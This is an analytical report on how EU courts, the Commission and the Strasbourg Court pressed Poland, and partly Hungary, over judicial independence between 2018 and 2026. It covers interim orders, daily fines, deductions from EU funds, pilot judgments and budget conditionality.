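The full court confirmed the order in December. An interim order requires an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judges may also weigh the interests on each side, which here strongly favoured the Commission. If Poland eventually won, the order would only have made it keep its old retirement rules a little longer. Without the order, the Supreme Court might have spent months deciding cases without being independent before a final judgment for the Commission. Courts in other countries might then have refused to recognise Polish judgments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the provisions of national legislation* (2018). Hungary joined the case on Poland's side but had no power to veto the order.

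### Why Poland obeyed

The Commission had recommended the same change in December 2017, alongside its Article 7 proposal, and Poland had ignored it for ten months. After the interim order, parliament acted in less than five weeks. The order's binding force must explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because Poland later resisted an equally binding order even with a daily fine attached.

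It helped that the judges had been out for only 15 weeks when the vice-president intervened, and that she prohibited Poland from replacing them. By contrast, András Jóri and András Baka both had successors in office long before they won their cases. The order also protected the First President, so the leadership of the Supreme Court had good reason to welcome the other judges back.

The order was also simple. It reversed one rule, and anyone could check whether a judge was back at work. The government also lost little in the long run by obeying it, since all the judges concerned were over 65 and would have reached the old retirement age within five years.

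The later orders threatened much more of what the government had built. They required it to stop using a new disciplinary body and to let judges examine whether their colleagues' appointments were lawful. Such reviews could have cast doubt on every judge appointed through the new National Council of the Judiciary, most of whose members parliament now chose. The higher stakes are probably the main reason Poland gave way in 2018 and resisted in 2021, though comparing so few orders can't prove it.

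### The Disciplinary Chamber

The same 2017 law created a Disciplinary Chamber inside the Supreme Court. The governing party gave it the power to punish judges for the content of their rulings, according to Euronews. The government said it needed its judicial reforms to root out corruption among judges.

The Commission sued Poland over its disciplinary system for judges in 2019 (C-791/19). On 8 April 2020 the EU Court ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's power over disciplinary cases against judges. The order didn't cover the chamber's power to let prosecutors charge or arrest judges. For a judge considering a ruling against the government, the threat of arrest was as serious as a disciplinary penalty.

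In a second action (C-204/21), the European Commission challenged the law of December 2019 that punished judges for questioning the status of other judges. The Polish Senate had tried to stop this law with an urgent Venice Commission opinion. The law took effect in February 2020, but the European Commission did not sue until 1 April 2021. On 14 July 2021 the EU Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the disputed provisions, along with the effects of the chamber's decisions allowing the prosecution or arrest of judges. The next day the EU Court held in its final judgment in the first case that the disciplinary system broke EU law.

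The vice-president refused Poland's request to cancel the July order. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki promised to close the chamber, but it was still open months later. In September the Commission asked for a fine, and on 27 October the vice-president imposed one of €1 million a day. A week earlier, Morawiecki had told other EU leaders that Poland would not "act under the pressure of blackmail", according to TRT World's *Top EU court fines Poland $1.2M per day in rule of law*.

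### What the fine cost

The fine ran from 3 November 2021, when Poland received the order. It was to stop when Poland had fully complied or, failing that, when the EU Court delivered its final judgment. The vice-president halved the rate from 21 April 2023, and the judgment followed on 5 June. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025) gives the dates and rates, from which the total follows:

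| Period | Days | Daily rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2021 to 20 April 2023 | 534 | €1 million | €534 million |
| 21 April to 4 June 2023 | 45 | €500,000 | €22.5 million |
| Total, without interest | 579 | | €556.5 million |

Poland did not pay the daily fines, so the Commission deducted them from EU payments due to Poland. It recorded a debt for each day and sent requests for payment, followed by formal notices that added interest. It then told Poland which payment it would reduce. For the 60 days from 30 August to 28 October 2022, for instance, it deducted €60.27 million from farm money, including about €270,000 in interest.

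The EU was also withholding pandemic recovery money from Poland, and it linked the money to similar demands about judges. TRT World put the amount at $42 billion and the fine at $1.2 million a day. At that rate, the fine would have taken about 96 years to reach the same sum.

Another weakness of the fine was that it was attached to an interim order, so it ended with the final judgment even though Poland had not fully complied. Losing the main case therefore reduced the financial pressure on the government. To obtain a new fine, the Commission would have had to bring and win a second case under Article 260.

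### What Poland changed and kept

Poland's parliament passed a law on 9 June 2022 that closed the Disciplinary Chamber and gave its work to a new chamber of the Supreme Court. The law took effect on 15 July. Poland told the Commission that it had done everything the order required and that the fine should stop. The Commission acknowledged progress on some points but refused.

In April 2023 the EU Court's vice-president found that Poland had carried out the order "to a significant degree" but not completely, and he halved the fine. Six weeks later the Court upheld the Commission's action.

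Closing the chamber helped judges facing discipline or arrest. But the daily fine had been running for seven months by then, and the recovery money was also at stake, so it is impossible to say how much the fine contributed. The recovery money was the larger sum, which suggests that it mattered more.

Poland left the source of the problem in place. Parliament still chose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which kept proposing candidates for judgeships. The EU Court was still ruling on the consequences in July 2026. In two joined cases about Polish appointments (C-96/24 and C-112/24), it held that an irregularity in a judge's appointment can by itself breach the right to an independent court if it is serious enough to make people doubt the judge's impartiality. *TSUE w sprawie wady systemowej*, a commentary in Rzeczpospolita, describes this as inconsistent with the court's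 earlier position.

### Poland's challenge to the deductions

Poland sued the European Commission in the General Court of the European Union to recover the money deducted for the period after the new law took effect, about €320.2 million with interest. In *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025), the court rejected all of Poland's arguments.

Poland first argued that it owed nothing because its Constitutional Tribunal had declared the EU Court's interim orders on the Polish judiciary unconstitutional. The judges replied that a national court's ruling could not cancel a debt under EU law. Poland then argued that its June 2022 law had complied with the order, but the EU Court's vice-president had already decided that it had not.

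Poland's fallback argument was better. The vice-president had halved the fine in April 2023 because of a law that had been in force since July 2022, so Poland asked for half of the money collected in between, arguing that the Commission should have taken its progress into account. This was partly fair, because a fine that stays the same until full compliance gives a government little reward for partial reform.

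The General Court answered that only the judge who had set the fine could change it, and only for the future. If the Commission adjusted the rate itself, it would be rewriting a judge's order. Poland could have asked for a reduction as soon as its law took effect but waited almost eight months, until 10 March 2023. If it had applied at once and received the same reduction just as quickly, it would have saved about €119 million.

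Donald Tusk's government had replaced Law and Justice by the time of the ruling, but it appealed too. Its Europe minister, Adam Szłapka, blamed the previous government for the fines but promised to use "every legal possibility" to recover the money, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland under former government* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* lists the appeals (C-296/25 P and C-297/25 P) for 8 September 2026, and they were still pending that autumn.

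Poland's prospects worsened in January 2026, when the EU Court ruled in the Turów mine case that even the judge who imposed a daily fine cannot cancel amounts already due. The outcome had been uncertain, since Advocate General Juliane Kokott had proposed that Poland should win, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced at the time. But the ruling makes sense as a deterrent, because a state that could erase its fines by complying or settling at the end could ignore an interim order for years without paying anything.

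### The Constitutional Tribunal rejects the EU Court

The Constitutional Tribunal ruling on which Poland relied dates from 14 July 2021, the same day as the EU Court's order on the disciplinary rules. The tribunal held that the EU Court had no power to issue interim orders about the organisation of Polish courts, so Poland did not have to obey them. In a second ruling, on 7 October, it denied Polish courts the power to examine whether judges had been properly appointed, which meant they were not to apply the EU Court's case law on appointments.

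The Commission sued over both rulings in 2023, and the EU Court upheld its action in full on 18 December 2025 (C-448/23). The Court held that a member state cannot use its constitutional identity to escape the values it freely accepted on joining. A national court that suspects the EU has exceeded its powers may refer the question to the EU Court, but may not decide it itself.

The judges also found that the tribunal was not an independent court established by law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2025) sets out the two defects. In December 2015 the new parliament elected three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. A year later the tribunal's judges were summoned to nominate candidates for its presidency and met the same day. One judge was absent, and eight of the 14 present refused to vote because they wanted to wait for him. The meeting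 still put forward candidates, without the majority support that the Polish constitution required.

Critics accused the EU Court of seizing power. Magyar Hírlap's *Döntött az EU bírósága* (2025) reported that János Bóka, then Hungary's minister for EU affairs, called the judgment a "constitutional coup". Brussels Signal's opinion piece *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) argued that the judges had made themselves the final authority in matters Poland had never transferred to the EU.

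The serious argument behind the rhetoric is that, if only the EU Court may decide how far the EU's powers extend, it is the judge of its own authority. Poland pointed out in the General Court that constitutional courts in many member states claim a right to review whether the EU has exceeded its powers. The EU Court answers that if each constitutional court could have the last word, EU law would differ from country to country. That is a good reason for having one final court, though it does not settle who should correct that court if it goes too far.

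The objection is weaker against the finding on the tribunal's membership, because the EU Court relied largely on Polish rules for that finding. In December 2015, before its capture, the tribunal itself had ruled the election of the three judges unconstitutional.

Magyar Hírlap reported that the Tusk government had already admitted the breaches, so the EU Court did not have to overcome a hostile government. But the judgment came nine years after the tribunal's disputed president was appointed, and it removed nobody. According to Polskie Radio, tribunal judges had reportedly gone unpaid for months after budget cuts, which the tribunal itself had ruled unconstitutional. This was awkward under a doctrine that began with judges' pay, because the tribunal also had members whose appointments the EU Court had not faulted.

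### Did the Commission sue too late?

The time between a measure and the first binding decision against it varied greatly:

| Disputed measure | Took effect | Commission sued | First binding decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court retirements | April 2018 | October 2018 | October 2018 (interim order) | 6 months |
| Disciplinary Chamber | April 2018 | 2019 | April 2020 (interim order) | 2 years |
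| Penalties for questioning judges' status | February 2020 | April 2021 | July 2021 (interim order) | 17 months |
| Irregular appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal | December 2015 and December 2016 | 2023 | December 2025 (judgment) | 9 to 10 years |

In the first three cases, the EU Court issued an interim order within months of the Commission filing suit, and in the first case within weeks. Most of the delay came before the Commission sued.

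*Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) puts this hesitation in a wider context. Using statistics on infringement actions and interviews with officials, it finds that the number of actions the Commission launched against member states fell steeply after 2004. The paper calls this deliberate under-enforcement of the law "forbearance". The Commission needs governments' support for the EU legislation it proposes, and it had begun to worry that it would lose that support if it sued them. The paper concludes that the Commission chose dialogue and gave up much of its role as guardian of the treaties to protect its role as "engine of integration".

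A fall in the number of cases does not by itself prove leniency, because governments might have broken EU law less often or corrected more breaches before the Commission went to court. The interviews provide evidence of motive, which the statistics cannot. Scheppele's *Treaties Without a Guardian* (2023) draws on the same research and calls the Commission's record on the rule of law "spotty at best".

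The Commission can fairly defend its caution before the Portuguese ruling, because its legal basis was uncertain and a defeat could have encouraged other governments to copy Poland. But the EU Court can develop the law only when someone brings it a case. A union of Portuguese judges brought one under Article 19, over a pay cut, while the Commission was still sending Poland recommendations.

The Commission's delay is much harder to defend after February 2018. It knew that Article 19 applied, and the Supreme Court case had shown how quickly an interim order could work. Yet it let the law on questioning judges' status operate for more than a year before suing. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* counts five infringement cases in which the EU Court had found Poland in breach of judicial independence by December 2025. Given these results, the Commission could reasonably have taken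 more risks earlier.

### One broad case or several narrow ones

Critics also thought the cases were too narrow. In 2013, when Hungary was the main concern, Kim Lane Scheppele had proposed a "systemic infringement action" on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. The Commission would combine several violations in one case and argue that together they breached the EU's basic values in Article 2. If the EU Court agreed, the government would have to repair the whole pattern, and small changes to individual laws would no longer be enough. Continued refusal could lead to harsher penalties than the existing ones.

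In 2020, after the first Polish cases, Scheppele, Kochenov and Grabowska-Moroz developed the idea in *EU Values Are Law, after All*. They argued that other member states, as well as the Commission, could bring such actions. This would allow cases to go ahead even when the Commission was hesitant.

Dimitry Kochenov, later one of the co-authors, had responded to the original proposal by examining four possible problems with it, including the bundling of violations and the choice of penalties. He judged two real and two imaginary. Matej Avbelj had also responded, but he rejected the proposal's premise. He doubted that any court, especially one above the member states, could protect values systematically in practice.

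Poland's experience supports the criticism that the actions were too narrow in one important respect. None of the actions in the table directly challenged the law that let parliament choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, even though the council shaped appointments throughout the system. Poland could close the Disciplinary Chamber, have its fine halved and keep the council as it was. A systemic action would have made such a partial repair harder to present as compliance.

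But a broad action would probably take longer to judge, because it gives the government more points to dispute and the judges more to decide. The Supreme Court order succeeded partly because it was narrow. Poland had to undo one rule, and everyone could see whether it had done so. An order to restore the independence of the whole judiciary would have been much harder to obey quickly, even for a willing government.

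In October 2018 the Commission could have brought a broad case that included the law on the National Council and still asked for an immediate order on the retirements alone. The council had only begun working under the new rules that year, so a judgment on it would have affected far fewer appointments than a later one.

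## Strasbourg judgments for Polish judges and the record of compliance, 2020–2026

People who had lost a case before an irregularly appointed Polish judge could complain to the Strasbourg Court that they had not had a proper court. They did not have to wait for the European Commission to sue. A turf producer, a barrister and a former president of Poland all won on this ground between 2021 and 2023. The Court awarded them modest sums at most and left Poland to repair its judiciary itself. In late November 2026, about 1,600 cases about the Polish reforms were still pending.

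### The test from Iceland

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a hearing before a tribunal "established by law". In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland*, decided in December 2020, the Grand Chamber explained what this means for the appointment of judges. Iceland had set up a new Court of Appeal with 15 judges, and an expert committee had ranked the candidates. The justice minister replaced four of the committee's top 15 with lower-ranked candidates, without properly explaining why. Parliament then approved the whole list in one vote, although the law required a separate vote on each candidate. Ástráðsson, who was appealing against a conviction for driving offences, lost before a panel that included one of the minister's four replacements.

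The Grand Chamber asked three questions:

1. Did the appointment manifestly break national law?
2. Did the breach concern a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, one that protects the courts from undue interference?
3. Did the national courts effectively review the breach and repair its consequences?

Iceland failed on all three questions. It failed on the third because its Supreme Court had acknowledged the irregularities but let the conviction stand.

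The second question stops a losing party from overturning a judgment because of a clerical error in the judge's appointment. The Grand Chamber also recognised that an appointment can fail the test even if it follows national law, when that law defeats the purpose of Article 6. Otherwise, a government could have passed the test by changing the law before making the appointment.

Iceland did not have to reopen every case the four judges had decided. The Grand Chamber added that legal certainty carries more weight as time passes after an appointment. That is sensible, since people need to rely on old judgments, but it benefits a government that keeps its appointees in place long enough.

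### Four Polish judgments

The Strasbourg Court first applied the test to Poland in May 2021, in *Xero Flor*. The applicant, a turf-growing company that wanted compensation for damage done by game animals, had taken a constitutional complaint to the Constitutional Tribunal. The panel included one of the three judges unlawfully elected in December 2015, so the Strasbourg Court held that the panel was not a tribunal established by law. It awarded the company legal costs but no damages, and it did not order Poland to remove the judge.

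Two months later, in *Reczkowicz*, the Strasbourg Court reached the same conclusion about the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber, which had rejected a barrister's appeal against her suspension. The defect here was that parliament controlled the membership of the National Council of the Judiciary, which gave politicians undue influence over everyone the council proposed as a judge. The barrister received €15,000. The Strasbourg Court told Poland to act quickly on the underlying problem but let it choose how.

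This reasoning also applied to the other chambers, because the same council had proposed judges for them. In later judgments, the Court extended it to the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber and, in *Advance Pharma*, to the Civil Chamber.

In *Grzęda*, the Grand Chamber ruled in March 2022 that Poland had breached a judge's right of access to a court. Jan Grzęda had joined the National Council of the Judiciary in 2016 for a four-year term, but a new law ended his term early, in 2018, and he could not challenge this in any court. The Court had found the same breach in the case of András Baka in Hungary. Grzęda received compensation, but his term would already have expired in 2020.

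The fourth case involved former president Lech Wałęsa and a former associate who had accused him of collaborating with the communist secret services. In 2011 an appeal court ordered the associate to publish an apology. Years later the Extraordinary Review Chamber quashed that final ruling at the request of Zbigniew Ziobro, then prosecutor general, as Rzeczpospolita's *Wyrok w sprawie Wałęsy punktem wyjścia. ETPCz wznawia sprawy przeciwko Polsce* (2026) recounts. In November 2023 the Strasbourg Court found that the chamber's judges had been unlawfully appointed and that the "extraordinary appeal" Ziobro had used made final judgments insecure.

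The Court awarded Wałęsa €30,000 and made his case a pilot judgment, a procedure used when many complaints have the same cause. The Court decides one case, tells the state what to fix and puts similar cases on hold. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Czas, który Polska dostała na zmiany, minął. Trybunał wraca do tysięcy skarg* (2026), Poland had to reform the membership of the National Council of the Judiciary, settle the status of the judges the Council had proposed and deal with the extraordinary appeal. The EU Court's narrower orders had let Poland avoid the first of these reforms.

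### The Constitutional Tribunal rejects Article 6

In November 2021, six months after *Xero Flor*, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared that parts of Article 6 did not bind the country. Ruling on a request from Ziobro, it held that the article was unconstitutional insofar as it treated the Tribunal as a "tribunal" and let Strasbourg examine the election of its judges.

In March 2022 it went further and denied both the Strasbourg Court and Polish courts the power to use Article 6 to assess the rules on appointing judges. It also held that a judge's "civil rights" did not include an administrative post in a court. Two dismissed vice-presidents of a regional court had won in Strasbourg on that point the year before.

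The Strasbourg Court had long applied Article 6 to constitutional courts when their rulings could decide someone's private claim, as in *Xero Flor*. There is a respectable argument against this, since a constitutional court reviews laws and so differs from the ordinary courts that the article mainly covers. But Poland had accepted Article 32 of the Convention, under which the Strasbourg Court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction. The Tribunal was also a poor judge of the question, because it was ruling on whether anyone outside Poland could examine its own membership.

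The Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, responded in December 2021 by invoking Article 52 of the Convention, a rarely used power to require a state to explain how its law gives effect to the treaty. In her report of November 2022, she concluded that Poland was not meeting its obligation to provide independent courts established by law. The procedure ends with the report and carries no penalty, and the Tribunal did not withdraw either ruling.

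### Interim measures for Polish judges

The Strasbourg Court refused interim measures to Armenia's constitutional judges in 2020, but from February 2022 it granted them to several Polish judges. The first was Włodzimierz Wróbel of the Supreme Court. Prosecutors wanted the Disciplinary Chamber to lift his immunity.

In December 2022 the European Court of Human Rights told Poland to suspend the transfer of three Warsaw appeal judges from criminal cases to labour and social security cases. The judges had applied European rulings on irregular appointments. In February 2023 the Polish government told the Court it would not comply. Such a transfer is a convenient way to punish a judge because she keeps her salary and title.

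The Strasbourg Court has since given judges more protection against such transfers. Another Polish judge, Biliński, had been moved between divisions after politicians criticised his rulings in sensitive cases. The Court held that protection against arbitrary transfer to another court also covers a move to a division that handles a different area of law, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 1/26* (2026), a bulletin from an association of supreme administrative courts. But this was a final judgment, while the three Warsaw judges had needed immediate help.

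The most ambitious order came on 5 May 2026. Parliament, now controlled by Donald Tusk's coalition, had elected six judges to the Constitutional Tribunal in March. President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of the opposition, swore in only two. The other four took their oaths in parliament without him, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them start work. According to RMF24's *Decyzja ws. sędziów TK*, he told them in writing on 4 May that he could not assign them cases or pay them.

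The Strasbourg Court ordered Poland to ensure that its authorities stopped obstructing the four new judges, according to Polskie Radio's *European court orders Poland to allow constitutional judges to take office* (2026). OKO.press' *ETPCz zakazuje prezesowi TK Święczkowskiemu blokowania czterech nowych sędziów* (2026) noted that the Court based the order on *Xero Flor* and on the need for the Tribunal to function properly. The *Xero Flor* judgment had brought the turf company only its costs five years earlier, but the Court was now using it to protect the Tribunal as an institution.

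The Polish government was delighted, although the case was against it, and Tusk said the state had to remove every obstacle to the judges' work. The Tribunal replied that Strasbourg had no power to rule on Poland's constitutional bodies or to act as a labour court, in a statement quoted in Do Rzeczy's *„Nie należy do kompetencji ETPCz”. Jest stanowisko TK* (2026). It also objected that the four had not first gone to a Polish court. This objection was stronger, although it is hard to see which Polish court could have made Święczkowski obey. On 12 May a Tribunal ruling in effect endorsed the president's refusal to swear the judges in, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026).

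An order from Strasbourg binds the whole state, but only the government answers to the Court. Here the government wanted to comply, but a captured court obstructed it. In 2023, by contrast, the government at the time defied an order that protected independent judges.

On 30 October one of the four, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, took over as the Tribunal's acting president and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation that defends judicial independence, criticised the takeover (Notes from Poland's *International Commission of Jurists criticises takeover of Polish constitutional court* (2026)).

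The two suspended men then asked Strasbourg for an interim measure of their own. The European Court of Human Rights' *European Court rejects request for interim measure* (2026) reports that a Chamber of seven unanimously refused on 17 November because the men had not shown an imminent risk of irreparable harm to their right to a fair trial. They had until 15 December to submit a full application.

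Święczkowski's supporters can fairly ask why the Court protected the four and not him. The difference is partly justified because his suspension was provisional and a disciplinary panel was due to review it within days, while the four faced exclusion with no end date. But only judges elected in 2026 had attended the meeting that appointed the disciplinary panels, so that review was hardly neutral. The Court's refusal to protect him did not settle whether his suspension was lawful.

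### The pilot judgment's deadlines

Poland originally had until 23 November 2024 to make the changes required in *Wałęsa*. The Strasbourg Court extended the pause in similar cases twice, by a year each time. The number of pending cases about the judicial reforms kept growing, from just over 1,100 in November 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *“Rule-of-law” cases against Poland adjourned* (2025), to about 1,600 a year later.

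The pause was a reasonable concession to a government that wanted to reform. But the president had blocked the main repair bill, and the delay was hurting the people whose cases were on hold. The civil liberties network Liberties (2026) found that 2025 had brought no tangible change to the Polish justice system. On 25 November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights announced in *End of adjournment in Polish “rule-of-law” cases* (2026) that the pause had expired two days earlier and that it had resumed examining the cases.

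The European Court of Human Rights delivered only 17 judgments on Poland in 2025, according to its country profile, so it can hardly decide 1,600 cases one at a time. Monika Gąsiorowska, a lawyer who specialises in Strasbourg cases, told Rzeczpospolita that the Court might sort them into categories and decide one case from each. Committees of three judges could then deal with the rest quickly.

Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister, estimated that compensation could exceed €12 million and called the situation "Armageddon" (Adevărul's *„Ne confruntăm, așadar, cu un adevărat Armaghedon”*). Żurek had won his own Strasbourg case in 2022 after losing his seat on the National Council of the Judiciary. His estimate comes to about €7,500 per case, and the EU Court's daily fine reached €12 million in 12 days. The bill will grow as irregularly appointed judges keep deciding cases, but it would have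 to grow a great deal to put real pressure on a government. The current government also has to pay it, even though it supports the reforms and the president vetoed them.

### What the compliance figures measure

The Polish cases are part of a growing backlog. *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied*, a 2025 study of EU member states, counted 650 leading judgments (those that require a change in law or practice) awaiting full implementation on 1 January 2025, up from 602 in the first edition in 2021. Over the same period, the average implementation time rose by a year, to five years and four months. In the 2025 study, Hungary had the highest share of leading judgments from the past ten years still open, at 74 per cent, and Poland was among eight states with more than half still open.

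The Council of Europe's annual report for 2025 shows that the total number of cases pending against all current members fell slightly during the year, to 3,889. But the number of leading cases rose from 1,149 to 1,162, and those under enhanced supervision, the track for the most serious problems, rose from 345 to 361.

Over ten years the gap between the two counts becomes very wide. These are the pending cases at the end of each year, from the charts in the same report:

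| | Hungary 2016 | Hungary 2025 | Poland 2016 | Poland 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cases | 54 | 49 | 34 | 57 |
| Repetitive cases | 386 | 121 | 191 | 105 |
| All cases | 440 | 170 | 225 | 162 |

(The text of the report gives slightly lower figures for leading cases in 2025, which add up to 48 for Hungary and 53 for Poland.)

By the measure in the bottom row, Hungary reduced its backlog by more than 60 per cent while refusing to execute *Baka*. Almost all of the reduction came from repetitive cases, which repeat a problem already identified in a leading case. The Committee of Ministers can close a repetitive case once the applicant has received whatever redress is still possible, often only compensation. The law that caused the violation doesn't have to change first, because the Committee continues to supervise it under the leading case. Of the 98 Hungarian cases closed in 2025,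 only six were leading cases.

Even among leading cases, those about easier problems are more likely to be closed. In 2025 Poland closed three, about fair proceedings and freedom of expression, largely by making officials and judges more aware of the Convention's requirements. Such training is cheap and takes no power from ministers. *Xero Flor*, *Reczkowicz*, *Grzęda* and *Wałęsa* all remained open. *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* found the same pattern across the EU, where new cases were generally easier to close than older ones about structural problems.

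The number of cases is also a poor measure of the number of people affected, because three-judge committees often join many applications in one judgment. Four such judgments against Türkiye in 2025 covered 2,557 applicants. If the Strasbourg Court handles the 1,600 Polish cases this way, Poland could soon pay compensation, close many repetitive cases and improve its statistics without changing how it appoints judges.

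A state's conduct when it is able to carry out a judgment is better evidence of defiance than an open case, which can have other causes. Lithuania took less than two years to carry out a judgment about its censorship of a children's book showing same-sex relationships, after its Constitutional Court declared the relevant provision unconstitutional. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had used the same kind of power to protect the disputed appointments.

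*Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* argues that Orbán's government in Hungary weighed what it would gain or lose by complying with each judgment. It openly refused to relax its policies on minorities, which won it votes. On the courts, it preferred superficial changes that left the distribution of power unchanged. This fits Hungary's conduct after *Baka*. A state that behaves this way is harder to confront than one that refuses outright, because it can always point to something it has done.

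### What the Committee of Ministers can do about refusal

The Committee's ordinary tools are regular examination, formal decisions and interim resolutions. These work only if the state cares what other governments think, and Azerbaijan is an example of one that doesn't. It sent the Committee nothing after 18 March 2025, although it had 397 pending cases, a tenth of the total for current members. At the end of the year, the Committee was waiting for information about payment in 169 of them. The Committee deplored the silence and repeatedly encouraged Azerbaijan to resume high-level talks.

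The Committee can take the stronger step of referring the case back to the Strasbourg Court under Article 46(4) of the Convention if two-thirds of all the representatives vote to do so. It must first give the state formal notice, and the judges do not reconsider their original finding of a violation.

States have been able to use this procedure since 2010 but have done so very rarely. They first used it in December 2017, over Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician whom Azerbaijan had kept in prison despite a Strasbourg judgment in his favour. Azerbaijan released him in August 2018, before the Grand Chamber had answered the Committee's question, and its Supreme Court acquitted him in 2020. The second referral concerned Osman Kavala, who was still in prison in Türkiye at the end of 2025.

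With one success and one failure, it is hard to say how much the procedure adds. Azerbaijan may have had its own reasons for releasing Mammadov, though the timing suggests the referral helped. Compliance was also easy to check in both cases, because it meant releasing a man from prison.

*Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* recommends that the Committee use referrals and its other tools more consistently when states persistently refuse to comply. *Baka* would have been a good case to refer before Hungary's change of government in 2026, because the Strasbourg judges could easily have checked whether Hungary had introduced court review of impeachments.

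A referral would suit the Polish cases less well now than before the 2023 election, when the government openly rejected Strasbourg's authority over judicial appointments. The Strasbourg Court could still find that Poland had failed to comply, because the president's veto does not excuse the state under the Convention. But the ministers who would have to answer for that failure proposed the reforms themselves.

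## Budget money withheld over the rule of law, 2020–2026

The EU money withheld in rule-of-law disputes far exceeds the €12 million that Poland's justice minister feared paying in compensation after Strasbourg judgments. European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?* puts the funds frozen for Hungary alone at over €30 billion. Viktor Orbán's government refused for years to change its courts for the Council of Europe, but it changed some of their rules in 2023 to get this money. The European Commission then released €10.2 billion, one day before a summit at which other leaders needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine. An adviser to the EU Court has since concluded that the release was unlawful.

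### Three ways to withhold money

The EU used three sets of rules. The best known is the conditionality regulation (2020/2092), which has applied to the whole EU budget since January 2021. The EU can use it only when a breach of the rule of law harms the management of EU money, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". A government that punishes judges for their opinions might therefore escape the regulation, unless the Commission can show that those judges are needed to check how EU money is spent.

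The Commission starts the procedure, but anyone can send it a complaint with evidence. The Commission says it treats these complaints as confidential and reveals a complainant's identity to national authorities only with permission (European Commission, 2026). This helps an official who fears reprisals, though she cannot make the Commission act.

The second route is the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, which provides grants and loans in return for reforms and investments that each state promises in a national plan. The Commission releases the money only when the state has reached the agreed milestones, so it can withhold payment without proving a breach.

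The third is a condition that states respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when they use regional funds and some smaller funds, such as those for asylum and border management. The Commission can approve a state's spending programme and still refuse to reimburse the costs until the state meets this condition.

| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Majority among governments |
|---|---|---|---|
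| Conditionality regulation | A rule-of-law breach that harms or seriously threatens the EU budget | Council, on a Commission proposal | Qualified: 15 of 27 states with 65 per cent of the population |
| Recovery fund | Unmet milestones | Council approves the plan; Commission assesses requests for payment | Qualified for the plan; the Commission consults national officials before paying |
| Fundamental-rights condition | Failure to respect the Charter in areas the funds cover | Commission | No vote |

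None of these routes shares the main weakness of Article 7, which gives a single ally of the accused state a veto. The accused state keeps its vote in the Council, but that makes little difference. To defeat a proposal under the conditionality regulation, a government needs 12 others on its side, or at least three others if the whole group represents more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of that population.

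### The EU Court approves the regulation

In late 2020 both governments threatened to veto the EU's seven-year budget and the recovery fund unless the other states weakened the regulation. EU leaders reached a compromise in December that left the regulation's text unchanged but delayed its use. The Commission would not propose any measures until it had written guidelines, which it would finish only after the EU Court had ruled on the regulation.

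Hungary and Poland then sued (C-156/21 and C-157/21). Their best argument was that Article 7 already covered breaches of the EU's values and required unanimity before any sanction. The regulation seemed to let the Council impose a sanction for the same conduct with far fewer votes.

On 16 February 2022 the EU Court dismissed both actions, holding that the regulation and Article 7 have different purposes. Article 7 lets the EU penalise serious and persistent breaches of any of its values. The regulation is narrower, because it protects the budget and applies only where a breach has a genuine link to EU spending. Once the risk to the budget has gone, the Council must lift its measures, even if the breach continues.

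The compromise had delayed enforcement by more than a year. The Commission opened its first case under the regulation, against Hungary, in April 2022, just after Orbán won another four-year term. It never used the regulation against Poland, where it relied on the other two routes.

### Hungary's money

In December 2022 the Council suspended 55 per cent of the commitments in three regional programmes in Hungary. It also banned the Commission from entering into new commitments with Hungary's "public interest trusts", the foundations to which the government had handed many universities. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches* lists the reasons as public procurement, the work of prosecutors, conflicts of interest, corruption and the trusts themselves, but does not include judicial independence.

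The EU addressed judicial independence through the other two routes. Hungary had to reach 27 "super milestones" in its recovery plan before receiving any regular payment, and four of them concerned the courts. Under the fundamental-rights condition, the Commission identified deficiencies in four areas: judicial independence, academic freedom, the right to asylum, and a "child protection law" that restricts content about homosexuality.

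| Date | Decision or event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Council suspends part of three regional programmes | €6.3 billion |
| December 2022 | Commission withholds payment under the fundamental-rights condition | Nearly €22 billion, including the €6.3 billion |
| December 2022 | Council approves the recovery plan with 27 super milestones | €5.8 billion in grants, later about €10 billion with loans |
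| 13 December 2023 | Commission accepts the judicial reforms | €10.2 billion becomes available |
| End of 2024 | First suspended commitments expire | About €1 billion lost |
| February 2026 | Total still frozen | About €18 billion |
| 29 May 2026 | Commission and new government agree on a release | €16.4 billion |
| 10 July 2026 | Finance ministers approve a revised recovery plan | €10 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | Council lifts the 2022 measures | €4.2 billion |
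| 20 November 2026 | Commission approves the recovery payment request | €10 billion, less any deduction for one unfinished measure |

The amounts overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. A regional programme could be blocked under two sets of rules at once, and meeting one condition did not release money held under the other. In December 2023, for example, the Commission lifted the general block on nearly €22 billion of regional money. But €6.35 billion stayed suspended under the conditionality regulation and other sums still depended on particular conditions, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023).

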